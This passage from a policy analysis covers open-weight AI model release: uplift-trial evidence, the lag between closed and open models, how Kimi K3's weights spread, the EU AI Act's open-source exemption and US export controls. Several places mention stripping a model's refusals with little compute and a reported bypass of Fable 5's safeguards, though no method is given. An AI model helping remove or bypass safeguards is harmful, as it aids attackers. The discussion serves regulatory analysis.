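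Hong and colleagues pooled the results from the individual tasks and estimated that the models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have done anything from reducing the novices' chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

With a result like this, whether the model can be released depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that may block a release only after showing that the model helps novices would have to allow this one, but a developer that must show that the model does not double a novice's chances would have to keep the weights closed. A treaty that prescribed the test but left the burden of proof to national law would therefore do little to harmonise release decisions.

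Because success rates were so low, only a much larger trial would narrow the range. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe, but better evidence that good scores on biology questions do not necessarily lead to success in the lab.

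### What a statutory test could still do

A test before release measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time. Much of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores came from letting the model search the web and training it to do so. Someone could connect a released model to a better tool years after it passed its tests. Small details of the set-up also affect the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt the developer had supplied. If a later test finds a problem with a released model, the regulator can no longer undo the release.

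A mistaken refusal is easier to repair than a mistaken approval, because the regulator can approve the model later. The law should therefore set the limit below the level of capability it regards as dangerous, to allow for better tools and more skilful attackers, though how far below is partly guesswork. An approval should also lapse if the developer does not publish the weights within a few months, since the tools will have improved.

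A statutory test would be most useful for stopping models that clearly fail, because if testers can get dangerous help from a model, attackers probably can too. A pass only means that these testers did not get such help in the time they had. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

The test would have to include copies of the model that have had their refusals removed and been trained further in the dangerous field, up to a budget that the law specifies. OpenAI has shown that a rich developer can do this. For smaller companies, a government institute might have to do the work or pay for it. The testers should be independent of the developer, keep some of their tasks secret, and count every submission of a similar model, including those to other countries' regulators.

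Test results could also determine whether a model is released in full or made available only to vetted researchers, as in proposals for tiered release. An institute should keep testing models after release. If a model proved more dangerous than expected, the institute could warn the people who need to defend themselves and lower the limit before the next model comes up for approval.

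## Observation: how released weights spread and how soon equivalents appear

How long a restriction can delay a dangerous capability depends on how soon someone publishes an equivalent model. Most estimates of this lag for 2026 are between four and seven months. Published weights spread much faster. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven companies were selling access to it the same day.

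### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months for January to May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day of the period, its researchers took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can meet that standard even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open model to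 have the higher estimated score, the average lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). A government should use the four-month figure to estimate the earliest date the public might have a given capability. The six-month figure is better for estimating when an open model has probably caught up.

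Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, four months would become nearly eight. According to the same analysis, however, the gap may look larger than it is if the outside companies that run open models for testers serve degraded versions.

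AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

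AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates how far the other open model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lags behind closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not the best of its time at hacking. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models a little, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

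| Capability and tester | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| Cyber, AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, AISI | Open models released April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that open models have been catching up in hacking, but AISI warns that this trend does not predict whether they will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July. Still, treaty drafters should not assume that the lag will keep shrinking or stay the same.

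### What the lag can say about a restriction

These figures come from a period when American companies mostly kept their best models closed for their own reasons while Chinese companies published theirs, so they don't measure the effect of a ban. An American ban on release would probably have changed the lag very little, because the open models that determine it are mostly Chinese.

A ban that also bound China could have made more difference, and Epoch's data give a rough idea of how much. Without the Chinese releases, the public might have had to rely on models like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, which scored 140.8. That is about 11 points below Kimi K2.6 and slightly below OpenAI's own o3-mini from January 2025. But American companies could have responded with stronger open models to win the customers Chinese companies had left behind. They could also have published less, since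 OpenAI had defended the release of gpt-oss partly by pointing to comparable open models. The data don't show which would have happened.

A joint ban would also have to account for the falling amount of computation needed to train capable models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a little over a quarter of the 2.1 × 10^25 it estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A legal limit of 10^25 operations would therefore have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, the stronger model.

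### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description released with the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time. It was the largest open-weight model then available. Moonshot's own results put it almost level with the best closed models on some tests. On one test of command-line work, for example, it scored 88.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. But it was far behind the leading American models in the hacking tests that The Decoder covered. One model's lag behind the leading models can therefore be close to zero on one task and long on another.

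Anyone could download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. Its licence lets "any person" use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model, and it excludes no country. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. These terms protect Moonshot's business. The licence also requires users to comply with applicable law, but this adds little for a government, whose laws already bind people within its jurisdiction.

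The Chinese newspaper article *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 developers were already waiting half an hour before Kimi K3's files went up on Hugging Face. The model collected more than 4,000 likes in its first 30 minutes, which Hugging Face's chief executive called a record. This shows how little time a regulator would have had to intervene, although likes are not downloads. 李 adds that Huawei and Alibaba had adapted their chips to run the model by the first day, as had Western computing companies such as Nebius and Fireworks. American controls on chip exports would therefore not have kept the model from running.

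On the day of the release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Competition had not yet lowered the price, perhaps because the larger providers needed Moonshot's agreement. But customers could now use K3 without a Moonshot account.

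Running a private copy is harder because the original files take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models, offers a compressed version that needs about 610 gigabytes of memory and picks the same most likely next token as the original about 79% of the time. An 861-gigabyte version does so about 90% of the time. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the smallest version produced 36 tokens a second on four of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

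In the discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the page for the compressed files, one user described running the model on much less hardware. The user had a second-hand server with 128 gigabytes of memory, loaded parts of the model from disk as needed, and got about one token a second. That might be enough for a single question about biology, but it would seriously hinder an automated attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. Writing that many would take more than three years at one token a second, and about a month at 36 tokens a second. The real times would be shorter, because much of the total is text that the model reads, which is faster than writing.

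An attacker would probably rent computing power from a cloud company. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. Supervising cloud companies could therefore reach most serious users of K3, if every country with such companies did it.

Altered copies appeared quickly too. Another uploader, AtomicChat, posted compressed versions, the smallest 555 gigabytes, while Unsloth was still preparing its own. The quality of such copies varies a lot. By Unsloth's own measurements, which favour its products, one rival version of similar size was about 21 times worse at predicting text. A test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular copy works, although for safety purposes the best copy is the one that matters.

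In early November, about 14 weeks after the first release, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published an improved successor of the same size, trained further for coding and long tasks. A country that had blocked K3 in July but had no way to stop the next version would have had to repeat the effort within four months.

Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's closed model Fable, and of using Nvidia chips that American rules restrict. Moonshot had not publicly responded. If the first accusation is true, K3 shows that selling access to closed models can shorten the lag before equivalents appear, which a release rule would not prevent.

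### Licences that exclude territories

Some developers publish weights but withhold permission from people in particular places. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its terms gave no rights to individuals living in the European Union or to companies based there, though people in the EU could still use products that others had built with the models. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbid use there. Regulation in those places probably influenced both decisions, but no law forbade the releases.

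These licences are the closest thing to an experiment in releasing a model in one place but not another. They are a poor test of a ban, because a licence does not stop a file from crossing a border. A host can ask users where they live and turn some of them away, but anyone elsewhere who has the files can send them on or upload them again. A person in Seoul can therefore get a working copy that they have no right to use.

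It is hard to know how many people do this. Hugging Face's public counters give downloads for each model but not the countries of the downloaders. They also count a person who tries a model in much the same way as a company that copies it to a thousand machines. Companies with lawyers probably respect the exclusions, since using an unlicensed model in a product would expose them to a lawsuit, but someone planning a crime has little reason to. The exclusions therefore probably keep the models from European and South Korean businesses but do almost nothing to prevent misuse, as the theory predicts when one place restricts a model and another permits its release.

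### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA models and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run a compressed LLaMA model on a laptop. People now use later versions of llama.cpp to run Kimi K3.

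The leak shows a risk of sharing weights only with vetted researchers. If a developer gives copies to 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. Vetting lowers the chance that each person leaks the weights, but the number of copies matters just as much. Researchers could instead study the model's internals on the developer's or a government's servers, without taking a copy.

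The LLaMA leak shows that once a restricted model leaks, people can obtain it without the developer's permission almost immediately. It does not show that every restricted model will leak, since Meta had not treated LLaMA as dangerous and would presumably have guarded a dangerous model more closely.

### Hosts and takedowns

Moonshot distributed K3 and its successor through Hugging Face, an American company, and also links to ModelScope, a host that Alibaba runs in China. An American order could make Hugging Face delete K3, but it would not bind ModelScope. The deletion would still have some effect, because popular programs fetch models from Hugging Face by default and casual users might not look further.

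Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had not licensed them, but Moonshot has given everyone permission to redistribute K3. A host would therefore need another reason to remove K3, such as a statutory duty. That duty would have to cover derivative models, which a host cannot find by looking for files identical to the original.

Peer-to-peer sharing limits what any such duty can achieve. In BitTorrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. K3's size is only a modest obstacle, since the full model fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

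A duty on hosts would be much more useful before publication than after it. Hosts could refuse to publish the weights of a large new model until the developer showed that a regulator had approved the release. This would stop most developers who want customers and a good reputation from releasing without approval, since they gain little from an anonymous torrent. It would work only if the main hosts in China, the United States and elsewhere all had the same duty. The LLaMA and K3 cases don't show whether such a duty would be effective, because the LLaMA leak broke one company's rules and no joint restriction existed when Moonshot published K3.

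## The European Union's AI Act and its partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already attaches conditions to the release of weights. It applies directly in all 27 member states, without national implementing laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models, so a member state can't become a permitting country by interpreting them more leniently than its neighbours. The Act places duties on developers of these models and excuses some open-source developers from part of them. It doesn't ban the models' release or require a licence for it.

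### What an open-source model escapes

The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from the models inside them, and has an open-source exemption for each. Article 2(12), quoted in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to Article 50's transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that interact with people, so the Act generally still applies to an open-source chatbot. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited".

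The exemption for models matters more for the release of weights. Under Article 53(2), a model qualifies if it has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the article with amendments up to July 2026. For these models, Article 54(6) also exempts developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* lists the duties that still apply to open-source models. The table below adds the duties that apply only to systemic-risk models.

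| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Open-source, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
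| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | Yes |

The developer of a closed model without systemic risk has only the first five duties, so it does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities either. The exemption therefore removes paperwork but does not directly affect safety testing.

The Act explains its reasons in its recitals, the paragraphs that precede the articles. According to Recital 102, open models help research and economic growth, and publishing their weights, architecture and usage information already makes them highly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, transparency and an open-source licence are not enough to exempt a model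 that presents a systemic risk. This seems right, because although outsiders can study a published model more easily than a closed one, their studies do not make it less useful to an attacker.

### Where the exemption ends

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply these provisions. They do not bind developers or the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

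Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, this can mean notifying the Commission before training starts. A developer that complied could give the regulator months of warning, compared with the ten days the public had with Kimi K3. But the developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

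A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safeguards that it has added or plans to add, which is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove many of these safeguards. The rule is less clear for filtered training data. A developer might argue that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so the filtering limited the model's capabilities and didn't just mitigate a risk.

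The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the best models improve. Suppose the leading closed models can build a particular kind of cyberattack in January, and an open-weight model can do so in July. By then, the closed models may have improved, and the open model's developer could argue that its model is not among the most advanced. An attacker could still do as much with it as with the closed models of January. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, as it would for comparisons between open models.

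The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power could apply to efficiently trained models such as Kimi K2.5. However, the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the weights are already public by then, the developer has to reduce the risks of a model it no longer controls. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold.

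The rules for counting operations can put a model below the threshold even when more operations than that went into making it. Developers must count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. But a developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, does not have to count the training of the larger model. It could train a closed model with 10^26 operations, distil it into one that took 5 × 10^24, and publish the smaller one without triggering the presumption. The guidelines also allow estimates to be wrong by 30%, so a developer that used 1.29 × 10^25 operations could in good faith report slightly less than 10^25.

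### Licences and payment

Below the systemic-risk level, the exemption depends on the licence. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may ask for credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms.

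A developer may verify users' identities for security, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence can restrict dangerous applications if the restrictions are proportionate and apply to everyone by objective criteria. A developer can therefore forbid the use of its model for weapons without losing the exemption.

The model must also be free of charge, and this condition covers more than the price of the model itself. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page lists technical support and other services related to a model among the ways of making money from it. Read literally, this could exclude almost any company with a business around its open models. Under the more lenient guidelines, a developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model works without them. The developer loses the exemption if it charges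 commercial users but not academics, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own platform behind a payment or advertisements. Putting the files on an open repository does not count as charging for them.

### Two cases

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is fifty times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model but half the figure for presumed systemic risk, and even a 30% error in the estimate would not bring it up to the higher figure. Unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, the exemption depends on its licence. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. OpenAI sells access to other models, but users of this one don't have to buy that access.

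The model therefore qualifies for the partial exemption, but OpenAI still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It gets no grace period because it released the model on 5 August 2025, three days after these duties began to apply. OpenAI's tests of a modified copy were voluntary, and another developer could legally publish a similar model in the EU without them.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is well above the threshold for the presumption. A common approximation of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The exemption is therefore unavailable whatever the licence permits. The licence would also rule out the exemption, because it requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly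 users when the model came out to get separate permission from Meta.

Since the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. It could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk because many newer models are far more capable, although the Commission would consider how far the model's training exceeded the threshold. If Meta succeeded, an open-source licence would then exempt it from some documentation requirements, but Meta's licence does not qualify, so it would still have to provide that documentation.

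The presumption puts the heavier duties on Llama 3.1, although gpt-oss-120b does better on most tests of reasoning. Ranking these two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order, as it did with GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5.

Kimi K3 would fail the licence test because Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to its models to sign a separate agreement. Whether it also exceeds the presumption's compute threshold depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on. By the same approximation, a model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time passes 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1.

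### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies a model can become the "provider" of the new version, the Act's term for the person or company responsible for a model. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others.

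Most dangerous modifications would fall far below this limit. In the data-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attacks used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and meeting the one-third test would take roughly 600 times more. Removing a model's refusals can take even less than those attacks did. The test does not protect against misuse, but it spares thousands of harmless fine-tuners the paperwork, and the European Commission expects few people to meet it for now.

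The original developer remains largely responsible for small modifications. The guidelines justify the one-third test partly on the ground that the developer of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so its tests before release should include fine-tuned copies and copies with refusals removed.

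Merged models are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a merged model's compute includes the operations used to produce all the weights being combined, so a model merged from two others of 6 × 10^24 operations each would exceed the threshold for the presumption. But merging takes almost no computing, so the person who does it would not pass the one-third test and might not count as the provider.

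### Duties after release

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, among the evaluations. A provider can do this testing before releasing the weights. It can also protect the weights from theft until then, but this protection serves no purpose once the files are public.

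The other duties are harder to carry out after release. Providers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, from the main training run through its use. A developer may not learn of an incident involving a private copy unless a victim, a researcher or the police report it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor. The code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on the models.

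Requiring providers to add safeguards before release and to warn users is probably the most a law can do while still permitting open release. The decision to release then matters more, because the safeguards may not last and a warning helps only people who want to use the model safely. A provider that took both steps would still need to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and Article 55 does not set a level of capability above which the provider must keep the weights closed.

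Providers may also choose other ways to comply. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It warns that it may send these companies more requests for information and access.

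### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 (European Commission, *Article 93*), it may also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where this is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that ignores a request for measures can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

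The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A recall could end nearly all use of a model on the provider's own servers within hours. It would do much less for published weights, because the developer cannot do any of these things to copies on other people's computers. The developer can only delete its own uploads and ask hosts and customers to delete their copies. The permission granted by gpt-oss's Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable, so people with copies may keep sharing them unless another law forbids it.

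A recall might still persuade banks, hospitals and other large organisations in the EU to stop using the model. That could help if the model had a fault that harmed its ordinary users, but it would do little about deliberate misuse.

The Commission could achieve more by restricting a model before release, and it could learn about the model in time through the notification rule. It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power before the first release, since the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. But the notification duty already applies to providers whose models are still in training, so the Commission could reasonably argue that it can. Even then, the release could go ahead unless the Commission acted on its own initiative.

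### Weights posted abroad

The Act applies to foreign developers who make their models available in the EU. A developer does this by uploading weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them, even for free, as long as it acts in the course of a commercial activity. The provider is the developer, not the repository's host. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 excludes no country, so the company probably has a provider's duties under the Act.

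A developer normally publishes the same weights worldwide, so if it tests them properly to satisfy the Commission, users and potential victims everywhere benefit. The Act can have this effect without a treaty, but only on developers who value European customers more than they dislike the duties. The Commission might be unable to collect a fine from a company with no sales or property in the EU, so such a company has less to fear from one.

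Developers can also exclude the EU in a model's licence, as some do. If the exclusion is clear, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. It would then be responsible for a model whose training it may know little about, so it would often do better to choose another one. A person who downloads the same weights from a foreign host for private use does not place anything on the market.

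In the earlier example with five countries, the Act could therefore keep an untested model out of many European products while leaving it available to European criminals. For models above the presumption's threshold, the Act protects most when the developer wants to sell in Europe and the Commission acts before release, and almost not at all when a developer in a country that permits release publishes the weights without regard to the EU.

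### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open source and AI* that the definition of open source is too loose. It warns of "open washing", in which companies call models such as LLaMA open while restricting what people may do with them. The guidelines address much of this complaint, since limits like Meta's on the number of users disqualify a licence. But a model can still qualify if outsiders cannot see its training data or reproduce it, which inno3 also objects to. This weakens the case for calling such models transparent, but publishing the data would do little to prevent misuse and might help an attacker restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out.

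Özcan and colleagues give a more relevant reason to think the exemption is too wide. An exempt developer does not have to produce any of the safety evidence that their tiered approach requires. Ending the exemption would not fully meet this requirement, because closed models below the systemic-risk level do not need safety tests either. But it would give the authorities access to the developer's documentation, including the results of any tests the developer had run.

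Those results could help the Commission decide whether to designate the model. The Commission can request information under Article 91, but it first needs a reason to look at a model whose developer never had to notify anyone. A modest change would keep the exemption for most models but require developers of models approaching the threshold to report training compute and test results before publishing the weights.

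Others find the exemption too narrow. inno3 also calls the exclusion of free and open systems largely formal, because the copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. A small team might find it harder to respect copyright reservations across billions of web pages than to write the documentation it is excused from. A developer that funds free academic use of its model by charging companies gets no exemption. These complaints are reasonable, and the EU could reduce some of the burdens without making dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. However, excusing open models from the systemic-risk duties would remove the requirement to test before release, which is the Act's main protection against a model that nobody can take back.

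## United States law: export rules, state statutes and free speech

No US federal statute requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, and no federal agency is responsible for approving releases. When the government wanted to restrict a model in 2026, it turned to export control, which Congress designed for goods and know-how going abroad. Export control exempts published information, so the rules as written let the government restrict a model kept on a company's servers more easily than one whose weights are public.

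### The published-information exemption

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and can generally require a licence only for an item that is "subject to the EAR". Under section 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified software or technology falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website that anyone can visit meets this condition.

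An open-weight model under a licence like Apache 2.0 fits this description. Models under other licences are less certain to qualify. In 2024, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that a model had to be available "without limitation on distribution" to count as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). Tencent's licences exclude some territories, and an American developer that copied those terms might lose the exemption. The most permissive licence is therefore the safest, so a law on dangerous technology oddly encourages developers to remove restrictions.

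A new model's weights are not yet public when the developer starts to upload them, so it is unclear whether the exemption for published material covers the upload itself. An older set of official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*) favours the publisher. It exempts technology that the transaction itself makes public, so a scientist needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal. The current wording, "has been made available", gives the government some room to argue that a file remains subject to export controls until it is online. But the current text also lists posting on the internet as a way of publishing, and the government's argument would leave the exemption with little effect.

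BIS has made two exceptions to the rule that published material is free of export controls. One keeps some published encryption software under control, a remnant of 1990s disputes over code. The other dates from 2020 and covers files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Model weights arguably resemble these files more than they resemble a scientific paper, because machines run weights and hardly anyone reads them. BIS might therefore be able to add an exception for weights with dangerous capabilities without new legislation, though it would have to defend the exception against a free-speech challenge.

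### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, BIS added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the list of controlled items. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for presumed systemic risk, and required a licence to send their weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a favoured list. The control did not apply to published weights, however large the model. BIS believed no existing model met the criteria but expected some to soon.

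The exemption for published weights also loosened the control on closed ones. A closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the most powerful published model, and BIS measured power by training operations. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, even if it performed better. As WilmerHale describes the criterion, it did not matter who had published the larger model, so a single Chinese release could have exempted all American closed models trained with fewer operations. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models has the same weakness, but in the BIS rule the weakness was part of the law.

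Companies could also train a published model further in private and export the result, as long as the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on filtered models used far fewer operations.

The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the control to weights that a foreign company trained in a data centre using controlled American equipment. It also set strict security conditions for data centres seeking standing approval to receive advanced chips. They had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines in windowless server rooms, and limit how fast information could leave to prevent anyone from extracting the weights. These conditions did not apply to "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a company could lawfully post weights that it had previously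 been required to guard.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it had issued four months earlier. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was "not enforcing" the model controls, which leaves some doubt about whether it had formally repealed the rule.

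### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. The requirement applied to foreign people everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

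*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says the trigger was a report, which reached officials through Amazon, that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed in a way that might help people carry out cyberattacks. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

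BIS may tell an individual company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this power extends to everything in the department's letter. One provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything. Users see the answer but not the weights, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. The essay points out that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs.

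Others think the government has a better chance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, and Cremean (2026) argues that courts generally defer to the government on export decisions. On 23 June, a company sued to challenge the directive.

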